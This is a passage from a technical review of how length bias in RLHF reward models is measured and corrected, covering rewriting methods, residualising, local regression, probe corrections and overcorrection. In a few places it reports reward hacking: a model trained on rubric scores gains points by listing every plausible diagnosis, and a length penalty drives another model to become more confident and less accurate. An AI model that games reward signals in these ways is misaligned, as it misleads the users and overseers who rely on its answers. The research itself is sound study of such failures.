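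An instruction can also change content while leaving length nearly the same. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) told three models not to use bullet points. Their answers were 89% as long as usual but, by GPT-4o's count, contained only 58% of the claims in their usual answers. That count leaves out any new claims, so the models may have mostly replaced claims rather than dropped them. Either way, word counts alone would greatly understate the instruction's effect.

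*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested whether length causes errors by limiting the length of seven models' answers, to 50 words for maths problems. A limit that tight also cuts the working a model writes before answering, so a change in accuracy could come from the lost reasoning.

How a model produces a brief answer also affects how much content is lost. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studied assistants whose stored notes recorded that a user was anxious and preferred brevity. When this user asked for a simple answer, Gemini left out must-know information in 68% of cases and DeepSeek in 47%. The rates fell to 44% and 19% when the model first listed one to three essential points without seeing the notes, and then had to include them. Experimenters could use this step to preserve essential content while they vary length.

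### Rewriting twice

Rewriting an existing response usually changes less than asking for a new one. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make responses longer or shorter but to "change *nothing* else", and it still made other changes. In one test, they asked it only to make a film review start with a consonant instead of a vowel, but it also fixed the review's many typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Someone comparing the two versions would attribute the two-point increase to the first letter.

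Their method, RATE, rewrites the response a second time to restore the original property. The twice-rewritten review started with a vowel again, had no typos and also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. For length, with $R$ as the reward and $y$ as the original response, the estimate is

$$
\begin{aligned}
&R(\text{longer}(y)) - R(\text{shorter}(\text{longer}(y))) && \text{if } y \text{ is short,}\\
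&R(\text{longer}(\text{shorter}(y))) - R(\text{shorter}(y)) && \text{if } y \text{ is long,}
\end{aligned}
$$

averaged over all responses. Reber and colleagues prove that this is right on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the effects of everything else.

One test of RATE used a classifier that scores how positive a film review is, and this score should have little to do with length. Long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive across the samples, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. As this correlation rose, the plain difference in score between long and short reviews grew and the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

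For several leading reward models, RATE's estimates of the length effect were much smaller than the plain difference in reward between long and short responses. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. A reward model built to correct several biases in FsfairX also improved less on length than the plain comparison suggested.

The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers in full, which show how the correction works. One is a short, carelessly typed answer about the history of first-person shooters. The reward model ArmoRM scored it 0.117, the longer rewrite 0.155 and the shortened version of that rewrite 0.147. Most of the gain remained after shortening, so it probably came from better writing. Across the eight answers, the longer version scored higher than the shorter one by an average of 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with two.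 Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the difference between the methods is large.

The first assumption is hard to accept for length. GPT-4o fixes typos whether it is lengthening or shortening a text, so that change cancels. But it is likely to add content when it lengthens and remove content when it shortens. These changes don't cancel, so RATE's estimate would include the value of that content. The error can also go the other way. If GPT-4o lengthened the short ibuprofen answer by adding the ulcer warning and some repetition, and then shortened it by deleting only the repetition, both rewrites would contain the warning. RATE's estimate would then include the value of the repetition but not that of the warning.

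Reber and colleagues checked the rewrites by comparing the rewards of the original responses with those of the twice-rewritten ones. The two sets should have matched if only the intended property had changed, but they didn't. Because this comparison can't identify what else changed, they also read samples, and they call the quality of the rewrites "ultimately a subjective judgment".

The wording of the rewriting prompt also affects what changes along with length. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) compared a longer and a shorter rewrite of the same response, with instructions to keep its factual content in both. Both versions went through the rewriter once, so the effects of its general tidying should largely cancel out. Fein and colleagues prompted for more explanation and additional context in their wordy maths solutions, so their test covers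 more than padding.

### Pairs that differ in length or in content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, try to vary length and content separately. They took 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred response was longer, and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of variant. The first kind changes the length but keeps the content, for example by adding or removing filler sentences or redundant phrases. The second changes the content but keeps the length about the same, for example by dropping details or replacing facts. This gave them about 474,000 pairs of the first kind and 471,000 of the second.

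Adding a length instruction such as "Answer in 5 words" to the question "What is an apple?" may change the answer's meaning as well as its length. The experiment's prompts therefore also include the original response and an instruction to preserve its core meaning.

The length check is simple but coarse. It divides responses into five bins, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens, and treats responses in the same bin as equally long, so answers of 210 and 370 tokens count as equal.

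The check on content is less convincing. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to test whether two responses mean the same thing, but they trained it on these same pairs, labelling every pair of the first kind as equivalent and every pair of the second kind as different. If GPT-4o-mini dropped a fact while shortening a response, the classifier was still trained to label the pair as equivalent. About 99% of the pairs passed, which shows mainly that the classifier could tell the two kinds apart.

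The published examples show how difficult the separation is. The original is a reply about a musician's albums. One variant was meant to add only redundancy, but it also mentions his enduring influence, which is a small new claim. Another variant, of equal length, calls his fourth album his fifth, so these pairs test accuracy as well as completeness.

Kim and colleagues use the first kind of pair to detect length bias. If a reward model prefers long answer A to short answer B, they shorten A to B's length, or lengthen B, and see whether the preference reverses. They call a pair biased if the preference reverses in more than half of these comparisons, and 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%) met this criterion. They had selected pairs in which the longer response won, so 47% isn't the rate in ordinary preference data.

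Some of those reversals may also be justified. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) found that only 2–6% of the sentences in ordinary answers restate something already said. Cutting an answer from more than 204 tokens to fewer than 98 removes over half of it, which would be hard to do without losing content. Rewriting both responses would also be fairer, because the comparison sets a GPT-4o-mini rewrite against an untouched response, which is the single-rewrite problem that RATE was designed to solve.

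They then trained a reward model on the variants, and the preference for length largely disappeared. When people had preferred a much shorter response, the original reward model agreed with them 24.9% of the time and the retrained one 49.3%, which is about chance. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, was also close to chance before and after retraining (48.6% and 50.6%). The retrained model had evidently stopped relying on length without becoming much better at recognising good responses. It was still more useful for training a chatbot. The chatbot trained on it won 32.6% of comparisons with a Llama 2 model and wrote answers averaging 1,118 characters, while the one trained on the original reward model won 28.5% and averaged 2,048 characters.

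Other researchers check rewrites more strictly or demand less of them. For subjects such as maths and code, *DynaCF* (2026) rejects a shortened response if any number from the original is missing. This would catch a missing ibuprofen dose but not a missing warning. *VoirDire* (2026) accepts that rewrites may change content even when they pass the checks, and requires only that the effect of such errors be small compared with that of the intended change. The best safeguard is probably to have people read a sample, since human readers in *Beyond Truncation* found harmful omissions that two automatic judges missed.

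### What an extra 1,000 characters earns

Medical benchmarks often score answers against a rubric of points that physicians expect to find, and a longer answer has more chances to include them. Hicks and colleagues' *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a benchmark based on clinicians' real chats, estimated how scores change with length under different verbosity conditions. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* drew on that analysis for its own length adjustment.

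The later benchmark asked two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, to interpret 406 clinical cases under three prompts. One asked for a concise but complete interpretation, one simply for an interpretation and one for a detailed interpretation. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 506 to 1,905 characters between the concise and detailed prompts, and Qwen's from 824 to 2,519. For each model and each of two types of case, the researchers fitted a line through the three average scores and lengths. The average slope, $\beta$, was 0.058 per 1,000 characters on a scale from 0 to 1. They then adjusted every answer's score:

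$$S_{\text{adjusted}} = \max\big(0,\; S - \beta\,(L - L_0)\big)$$

Here $S$ is the original score, $L$ is the answer's length and $L_0$ is the median length for that type of case, either 1,151 or 1,730 characters. Answers with a serious safety error kept a score of zero. On the standardised cases, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro's score fell from 0.453, which had put it in second place, to 0.407, while Kimi-K3's score rose from 0.442 to 0.456, moving it from fourth place to second.

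The benchmark's developers state that the slope combines the instruction's effects on length and on content. In the padding example, it corresponds to the score change $0.1 + 1.2a$, where $a$ depends on how the two models respond to a request for detail. Most of the slope probably comes from content, because the grader judges each criterion separately and repeating a sentence can't satisfy a criterion that the sentence didn't already meet. Many criteria also require the answer to name a supporting source. The prompts didn't ask for one, but a model may be more likely to name one when told to go into detail.

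*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern when it trained a model on rubric scores. As answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but meeting criteria that require something to be absent was essentially unrelated to length. These findings are correlations, and the extra claims also created more chances for error. A model can gain points by mentioning every plausible diagnosis, but a busy clinician may not want such an answer even if each sentence is relevant.

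That might justify a penalty for length, but the slope is a poor guide to its size because it measures how much extra text raises the score, not how much it burdens the reader. Using an average slope also affects models unequally. On the standardised cases, DeepSeek gained 0.079 per 1,000 extra characters and Qwen gained 0.042. After 0.058 is subtracted from each, DeepSeek still gains from writing more, while Qwen loses. The developers describe the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis that doesn't remove the influence of length.

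An experiment could separate the two parts of the slope by assigning content as well as length. Researchers would list the relevant points for each question, tell a system how many to cover and in how many words, and vary the two numbers independently. In the padding example, this would give the same coefficients as the regression, 0.1 for length and 1.2 for completeness. But researchers would only have to check that each answer covers its assigned points, rather than infer completeness from the finished answer.

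## Subtracting the length effect from a reward

A developer who has estimated a length coefficient can multiply it by each response's length and subtract the result from the reward. The developer then uses the corrected reward to choose between drafts or train a chatbot, so an error in the coefficient changes what the system writes. If the coefficient includes some of the reward for completeness, the subtraction removes that too.

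### When residualising improves a reward

Suppose quality is simply completeness, $C$, with variance 1. Padding, $P$, is independent of completeness and has variance $s^2$. The reward model adds a bonus of $d$ for each unit of length:

$$L = C + P, \qquad R = C + dL = (1+d)C + dP.$$

The correlation between the reward and quality is

$$\mathrm{corr}(R, C) = \frac{1+d}{\sqrt{(1+d)^2 + d^2 s^2}}.$$

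Residualising means regressing the reward on length alone and subtracting the prediction. (Using excess length as a regressor is different, because it adjusts the length variable and leaves the score alone.) The slope of that regression is

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(R, L)}{\mathrm{var}(L)} = d + \frac{1}{1+s^2}.$$

The second term is there because longer responses tend to be more complete. Subtracting the whole slope leaves

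$$R - \left(d + \frac{1}{1+s^2}\right)L = C - \frac{L}{1+s^2} = \frac{s^2C - P}{1+s^2},$$

and the correlation of this corrected reward with quality is $s/\sqrt{1+s^2}$. The bonus $d$ no longer appears, so residualising produces the same corrected reward whether the original bonus was large, small or zero. An unbiased reward model, which starts with a correlation of 1, can only get worse.

Residualising therefore raises the correlation with quality only if

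$$\frac{s^2}{1+s^2} > \frac{(1+d)^2}{(1+d)^2 + d^2s^2},$$

which simplifies to $s^2 > 1 + 1/d$ for a positive bonus. With $d = 0.5$, the variance of padding has to be more than three times that of content. With a milder bonus of 0.1, it has to be more than eleven times as large.

| Variance of padding | Reward and length, before | Reward and quality, before | Reward and quality, after |
|---|---|---|---|
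| 1 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The table gives correlations for $d = 0.5$. In both rows, the reward correlates strongly with length before the correction and not at all afterwards, but the correction makes the reward worse in the first row and better in the second. A developer who checked only the correlation with length would judge both corrections equally successful.

Subtracting only $dL$ would recover $C$ exactly. The fitted slope is 1.0 in the first row, which is twice the bonus, and 0.7 in the second. With this bonus, subtracting $L$ times any coefficient below 0.75 improves the reward, while a larger coefficient makes it worse than no correction.

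To estimate $d$, the developer has to regress the reward on length and completeness together, which requires a good measure of completeness. If half the variance of the measure is noise, the estimated length coefficient in the first row is 0.83 instead of 0.50. Subtracting the length effect based on this estimate lowers the reward's correlation with quality from 0.95 to 0.89, so even a correction that controls for completeness can make the reward worse if the measure is poor.

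The coefficient also depends on the responses used to estimate it. If a developer estimated the slope of 1.0 on responses with little padding and applied it to the responses in the second row, the correlation with quality would fall from 0.83 to 0.45.

The size of each incentive also matters in training. If content and padding are normally distributed and training uses the usual penalty for departing from the starting model, reinforcement learning shifts the average of each in proportion to its weight in the reward times its variance. Lamparth and colleagues also use this result. The relative shifts for the first row are as follows.

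| Reward used in training | Shift in content | Shift in padding |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Bonus of 0.5 per unit subtracted | +1.0 | 0 |
| Residualised | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Residualising removes the padding but also cuts the gain in content to a third. Even the exact correction reduces that gain, because the length bonus also rewarded content.

### Local regression

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fit a curve to rewards by local regression (LOESS), because a straight line only crudely describes how rewards rise with length. For each response, the method takes the one-third of the dataset closest in length and fits a line to those rewards, giving the nearest responses the most weight. It then repeats the fit with less weight on responses whose rewards are far from the curve. The curve's height at a response's length is the estimated bias,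 and the method subtracts it from that response's reward. This requires no new labels or training, and correcting 300,000 responses takes 30 seconds on one processor.

The method treats each reward as a true reward plus a bias that depends only on length. It assumes that the bias changes gradually with length and that the data include enough responses at every length. Its most demanding assumption is that the average true reward is the same at every length. This is false in the padding example, and if the features are normally distributed, the local regression would reproduce the straight line and its excessive slope.

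The ibuprofen answers show how the correction can go wrong. Answer B, with the warning and the repetition, scored 1.15 points higher than answer A. If rewards in the dataset typically rose by 1.20 between 80 and 240 words, the correction would subtract 1.20 from B's lead and put A ahead by 0.05. It would subtract the same amount even if all of B's extra words had been useful.

Huang and colleagues recognise that independence can fail for some prompts, such as requests for concise answers, so they add a constant that scales the correction up or down. In the padding example, the right constant is 0.50 when the variance of padding is 1 and 0.71 when it is 4, but we again need to know $d$ to find it.

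Across 33 reward models, the correction raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 2.93 points, or 3.11 when combined with a simple length penalty. The largest loss was about one point. The gain is useful, but RewardBench favours corrections that make a reward model prefer short answers, since always picking the shorter response would score 60%. The best constant that Huang and colleagues tried on RewardBench was 1.4, which subtracts more than the whole fitted effect.

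Their training results are better evidence. They labeled pairs of responses with two reward models, FsfairX and GRM, and trained two chatbots on the labels. The next table compares the original and corrected rewards.

| Chatbot and reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters | Benchmark average, untrained | Original reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 41.8% → 51.4% | 2,404 → 1,867 | 62.7 | 60.5 | 61.9 |
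| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 41.0% → 50.5% | 2,438 → 1,858 | 62.7 | 60.9 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 62.8% → 69.5% | 2,365 → 1,798 | 63.7 | 58.9 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 63.2% → 70.5% | 2,106 → 1,780 | 63.7 | 55.3 | 58.3 |

Length-controlled win rates may miss what the shorter answers left out, so the last three columns add a separate check, the average score on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Training lowered these scores in every case, but by less with the corrected reward, so the original reward had probably encouraged something more harmful than thoroughness. A plain penalty of 0.001 points per character did almost as well on these benchmarks, and slightly better in one of the four cases.

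### Should the correlation be zero?

In the padding example, a perfect reward, $R = C$, correlates with length at 0.71 when the variance of padding is 1 and at 0.45 when it is 4. Forcing either correlation to zero would remove information about quality from the reward.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) raise this doubt about their own method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They train a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone, then retrain the reward model to match human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with those predictions. They alternate between these two steps. The predicted score rises steeply with length up to about 100 tokens and then flattens, so a linear penalty would have penalized long answers too much.

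The following table gives the percentage of human choices that the reward models predicted correctly. People chose the longer response in 58% of the pairs.

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, corrected | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

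Ranking responses purely by length would score 100% in the middle column, so Zhao and colleagues argue that the losses there come from removing this shortcut. That is probably true of many of the lost pairs, but we can't tell from the accuracy figures how many of the longer responses in those pairs were really better.

The corrected reward models produced better chatbots. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on the corrected labels, its ordinary win rate rose from 61.7% to 67.3%, while its answers shrank from 1,089 characters to 757. A judge's preference for long answers can't explain the higher win rate, since it would have lowered it. The gain for Gemma was smaller, from 59.8% to 61.6%.

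Even so, Zhao and colleagues call it an open question whether human preferences are entirely independent of length. They note that people tend to rate thorough explanations with supporting evidence above brief, vague ones, and that some users explicitly ask for detail. In their experiments, moving the correlation between reward and length towards zero helped on this dataset, but a small positive correlation might have helped more.

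The right correlation probably also varies by prompt. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast open-ended questions, where people tend to prefer longer answers, with specific ones, such as what makes garlic spicy. Their reward model has separate outputs for quality and length, and a third output, computed from the prompt, that sets the weight of the length score. They compared it with training on length-balanced data and with ODIN, which learns the same two scores but discards the one for length. The table shows results on WebGPT, the dataset of questions with long answers.

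| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors, longer answer chosen | Errors, shorter answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Both uniform corrections more than doubled the errors on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer, and both lowered overall accuracy. The adaptive model avoided the drop in overall accuracy. On two other datasets and with two other base models, it beat both uniform corrections in all four comparisons, but it beat the uncorrected reward model in only one.

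Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the fourth column "length-sensitive", which means only that the annotator chose the longer answer. Annotators may choose longer answers because they want detail or because they like wordiness, and a model gains accuracy by matching either preference. The adaptive model is therefore better evidence that human preferences about length depend on the question than that those preferences are right.

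### Correlations within prompts

The adaptive model's overall correlation with length is close to zero even though it uses length differently for different prompts. An overall correlation can also appear when a model ignores length. Suppose a reward model ignores length when it compares answers to the same prompt, but its average scores rise steadily from 1 on factual questions, with answers of about 100 words, to 3 on essay questions, with answers of about 500 words. A regression across all the prompts then gives a length effect of 0.5 points per 100 words. Subtracting this effect lowers a 600-word essay's score by half a point relative to a 500-word essay on the same topic, so the correction introduces a bias against longer answers.

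Lamparth and colleagues found signs of this when they retested the local regression on five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of several answers to one prompt, depends only on differences within that prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models ended up with negative correlations, three of them larger in size than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five models ended up with positive correlations, and those of the four newer models were larger than before. This may be because harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, so the regression estimates that length lowers rewards and adds points to long solutions.

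The effect on the selected answers was mixed. The length-controlled win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and accuracy on the maths problems fell by 3.6 points for one model. These losses were not visible in the overall correlation, which was near zero.

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal activations instead. Just before the model computes a score, its state is a long list of numbers, $h$. They average these states over wordy correct solutions and over concise correct solutions to the same problems, and take the difference as a direction, $p$, scaled to length 1. They then remove the part of each state that lies along that direction:

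$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

This probe correction subtracts the reward model's representation of wordiness rather than the word count. It also rests on a better comparison than a regression on length, because the question and the correctness of the answer stay the same when the wordiness changes. In the padding example, removing only the reward for padding would leave $(1+d)C$, which still ranks answers perfectly by completeness. The real expansions also added explanation, though, so the probe's direction probably includes some content.

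The correction can raise the scores of long answers as well as lower them. On RewardBench 2, it cut the correlation between score and length from 0.611 to 0.067 for the older DeBERTa model, which favoured wordy answers. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalised wordy maths solutions too heavily, it raised the correlation slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305. A method designed to bring the correlation to zero would have lowered it for Skywork-Llama-8B and made that model's error worse.

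In best-of-64 selection on AlpacaEval prompts, with a direction fitted to separate prompts of the same kind, the correction reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models. Accuracy on school maths rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The gains are modest, but this correction did better than the local regression on both AlpacaEval measures. Lamparth and colleagues also report the gain on four of five models, but this isn't independent confirmation because the two papers share several authors.

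### Corrections that go too far

Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes of overcorrection. In scale overshoot, the developer subtracts too much of a feature unrelated to quality, and a smaller coefficient fixes the problem. In target misspecification, the feature carries information about quality and the correction removes that information, a problem that rescaling generally can't fix.

The padding example has elements of both. The slope is too large because longer responses tend to be more complete, but a smaller coefficient would still recover $C$ because the bonus is the same for every response. If the reward model gave too much reward for length on factual questions and the right amount on travel plans, no single coefficient would be correct for both.

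In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They repeated each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
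| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Answers became only 17% shorter, but the model lost more than a quarter of its correct answers and grew more confident. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, which suggests the model still had its knowledge.

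Lamparth and colleagues classify this result as harmful bias substitution, not overcorrection, because the training pressure moved from length to another feature, confidence. Phrases that express doubt make answers longer, and reward models already tend to prefer confident answers, so a length penalty adds to the pressure to drop these phrases. This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, since a trivia answer needs only a few words. The shorter responses may also have left out reasoning that helped the model find the correct answer.

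The experiment doesn't show that every length correction is this harmful. It used penalties fixed in advance, not estimated from the reward model's own length effect. The reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, already gave wordy maths solutions lower scores, so it may have needed little or no penalty.

Correcting the training data can overshoot too. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on 74,508 preference pairs and tested it on RM-Bench. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted in the benchmark's easy comparisons, plainer in the hard ones, and matched in style to the incorrect answer in the normal ones. Their method, patterning, estimates how each training pair affects performance on these groups and weights the pair accordingly. As a baseline, they set the weights from the difference in word count alone.

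| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length-only weights | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The length-only weights reversed the bias. The original reward model did 45.6 points better when the correct answer had the more elaborate style, while the model with length-only weights did 25.7 points worse. The hard comparisons alone would show a gain of 30 points.

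The baseline was a single run, and Wang and colleagues caution that they didn't tune it. Its weights were also very aggressive. Their formula makes a pair's weight negative once the preferred answer's length advantage is about 0.4 standard deviations above average, and their training procedure then swaps the preferred and rejected answers. This probably taught the reward model that many good long answers were bad, so gentler weights might have worked better.

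Patterning had a milder form of the same problem, which Wang and colleagues traced to particular training pairs. Some RM-Bench prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these is a full answer, and the wrong one is often a short refusal. On the easy comparisons of this type, patterning cut accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2%. The training data contained 2,112 pairs in which a substantive answer had beaten a refusal less than half as long. The longer response won these pairs because it answered the question, so discounting its length also discounted its quality. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. Resetting their weights to 1 raised accuracy to 83.0% without reducing the gain on the hard comparisons.

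### What a fixed test set can miss

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a check can't reliably distinguish a good correction from a harmful one. They construct four cases that differ only in the chatbot that the reward will train. The reward model, correction, test responses and true quality scores are the same, so every possible test score is also the same. After training, the first chatbot improves, the second improves but picks up a new bias, the third swaps one bias for another without improving, and the fourth gets worse.

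This can happen because training changes which responses the chatbot writes, and each chatbot starts from different habits. If a chatbot's short answers also tend to be its overconfident ones, a length penalty will make it more confident. Another chatbot may not have this habit, and the test responses can't reveal the difference because neither chatbot wrote them. Knowing the true quality of every test response doesn't help either. The proof uses a simplified mathematical setting and shows only that these failures are possible, not how common they are.

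A companion theorem shows that a developer can tell the four outcomes apart by measuring the trained chatbots' own answers, provided the developer can measure true quality and knows which other features to check. Both conditions are hard to meet for open-ended questions. As a practical substitute, Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a corrected reward with at least two different starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting reward biases and found none that reported enough to establish success in this sense. Twelve showed that the trained chatbot had improved, but none of the 30 measured whether it had also become more confident.
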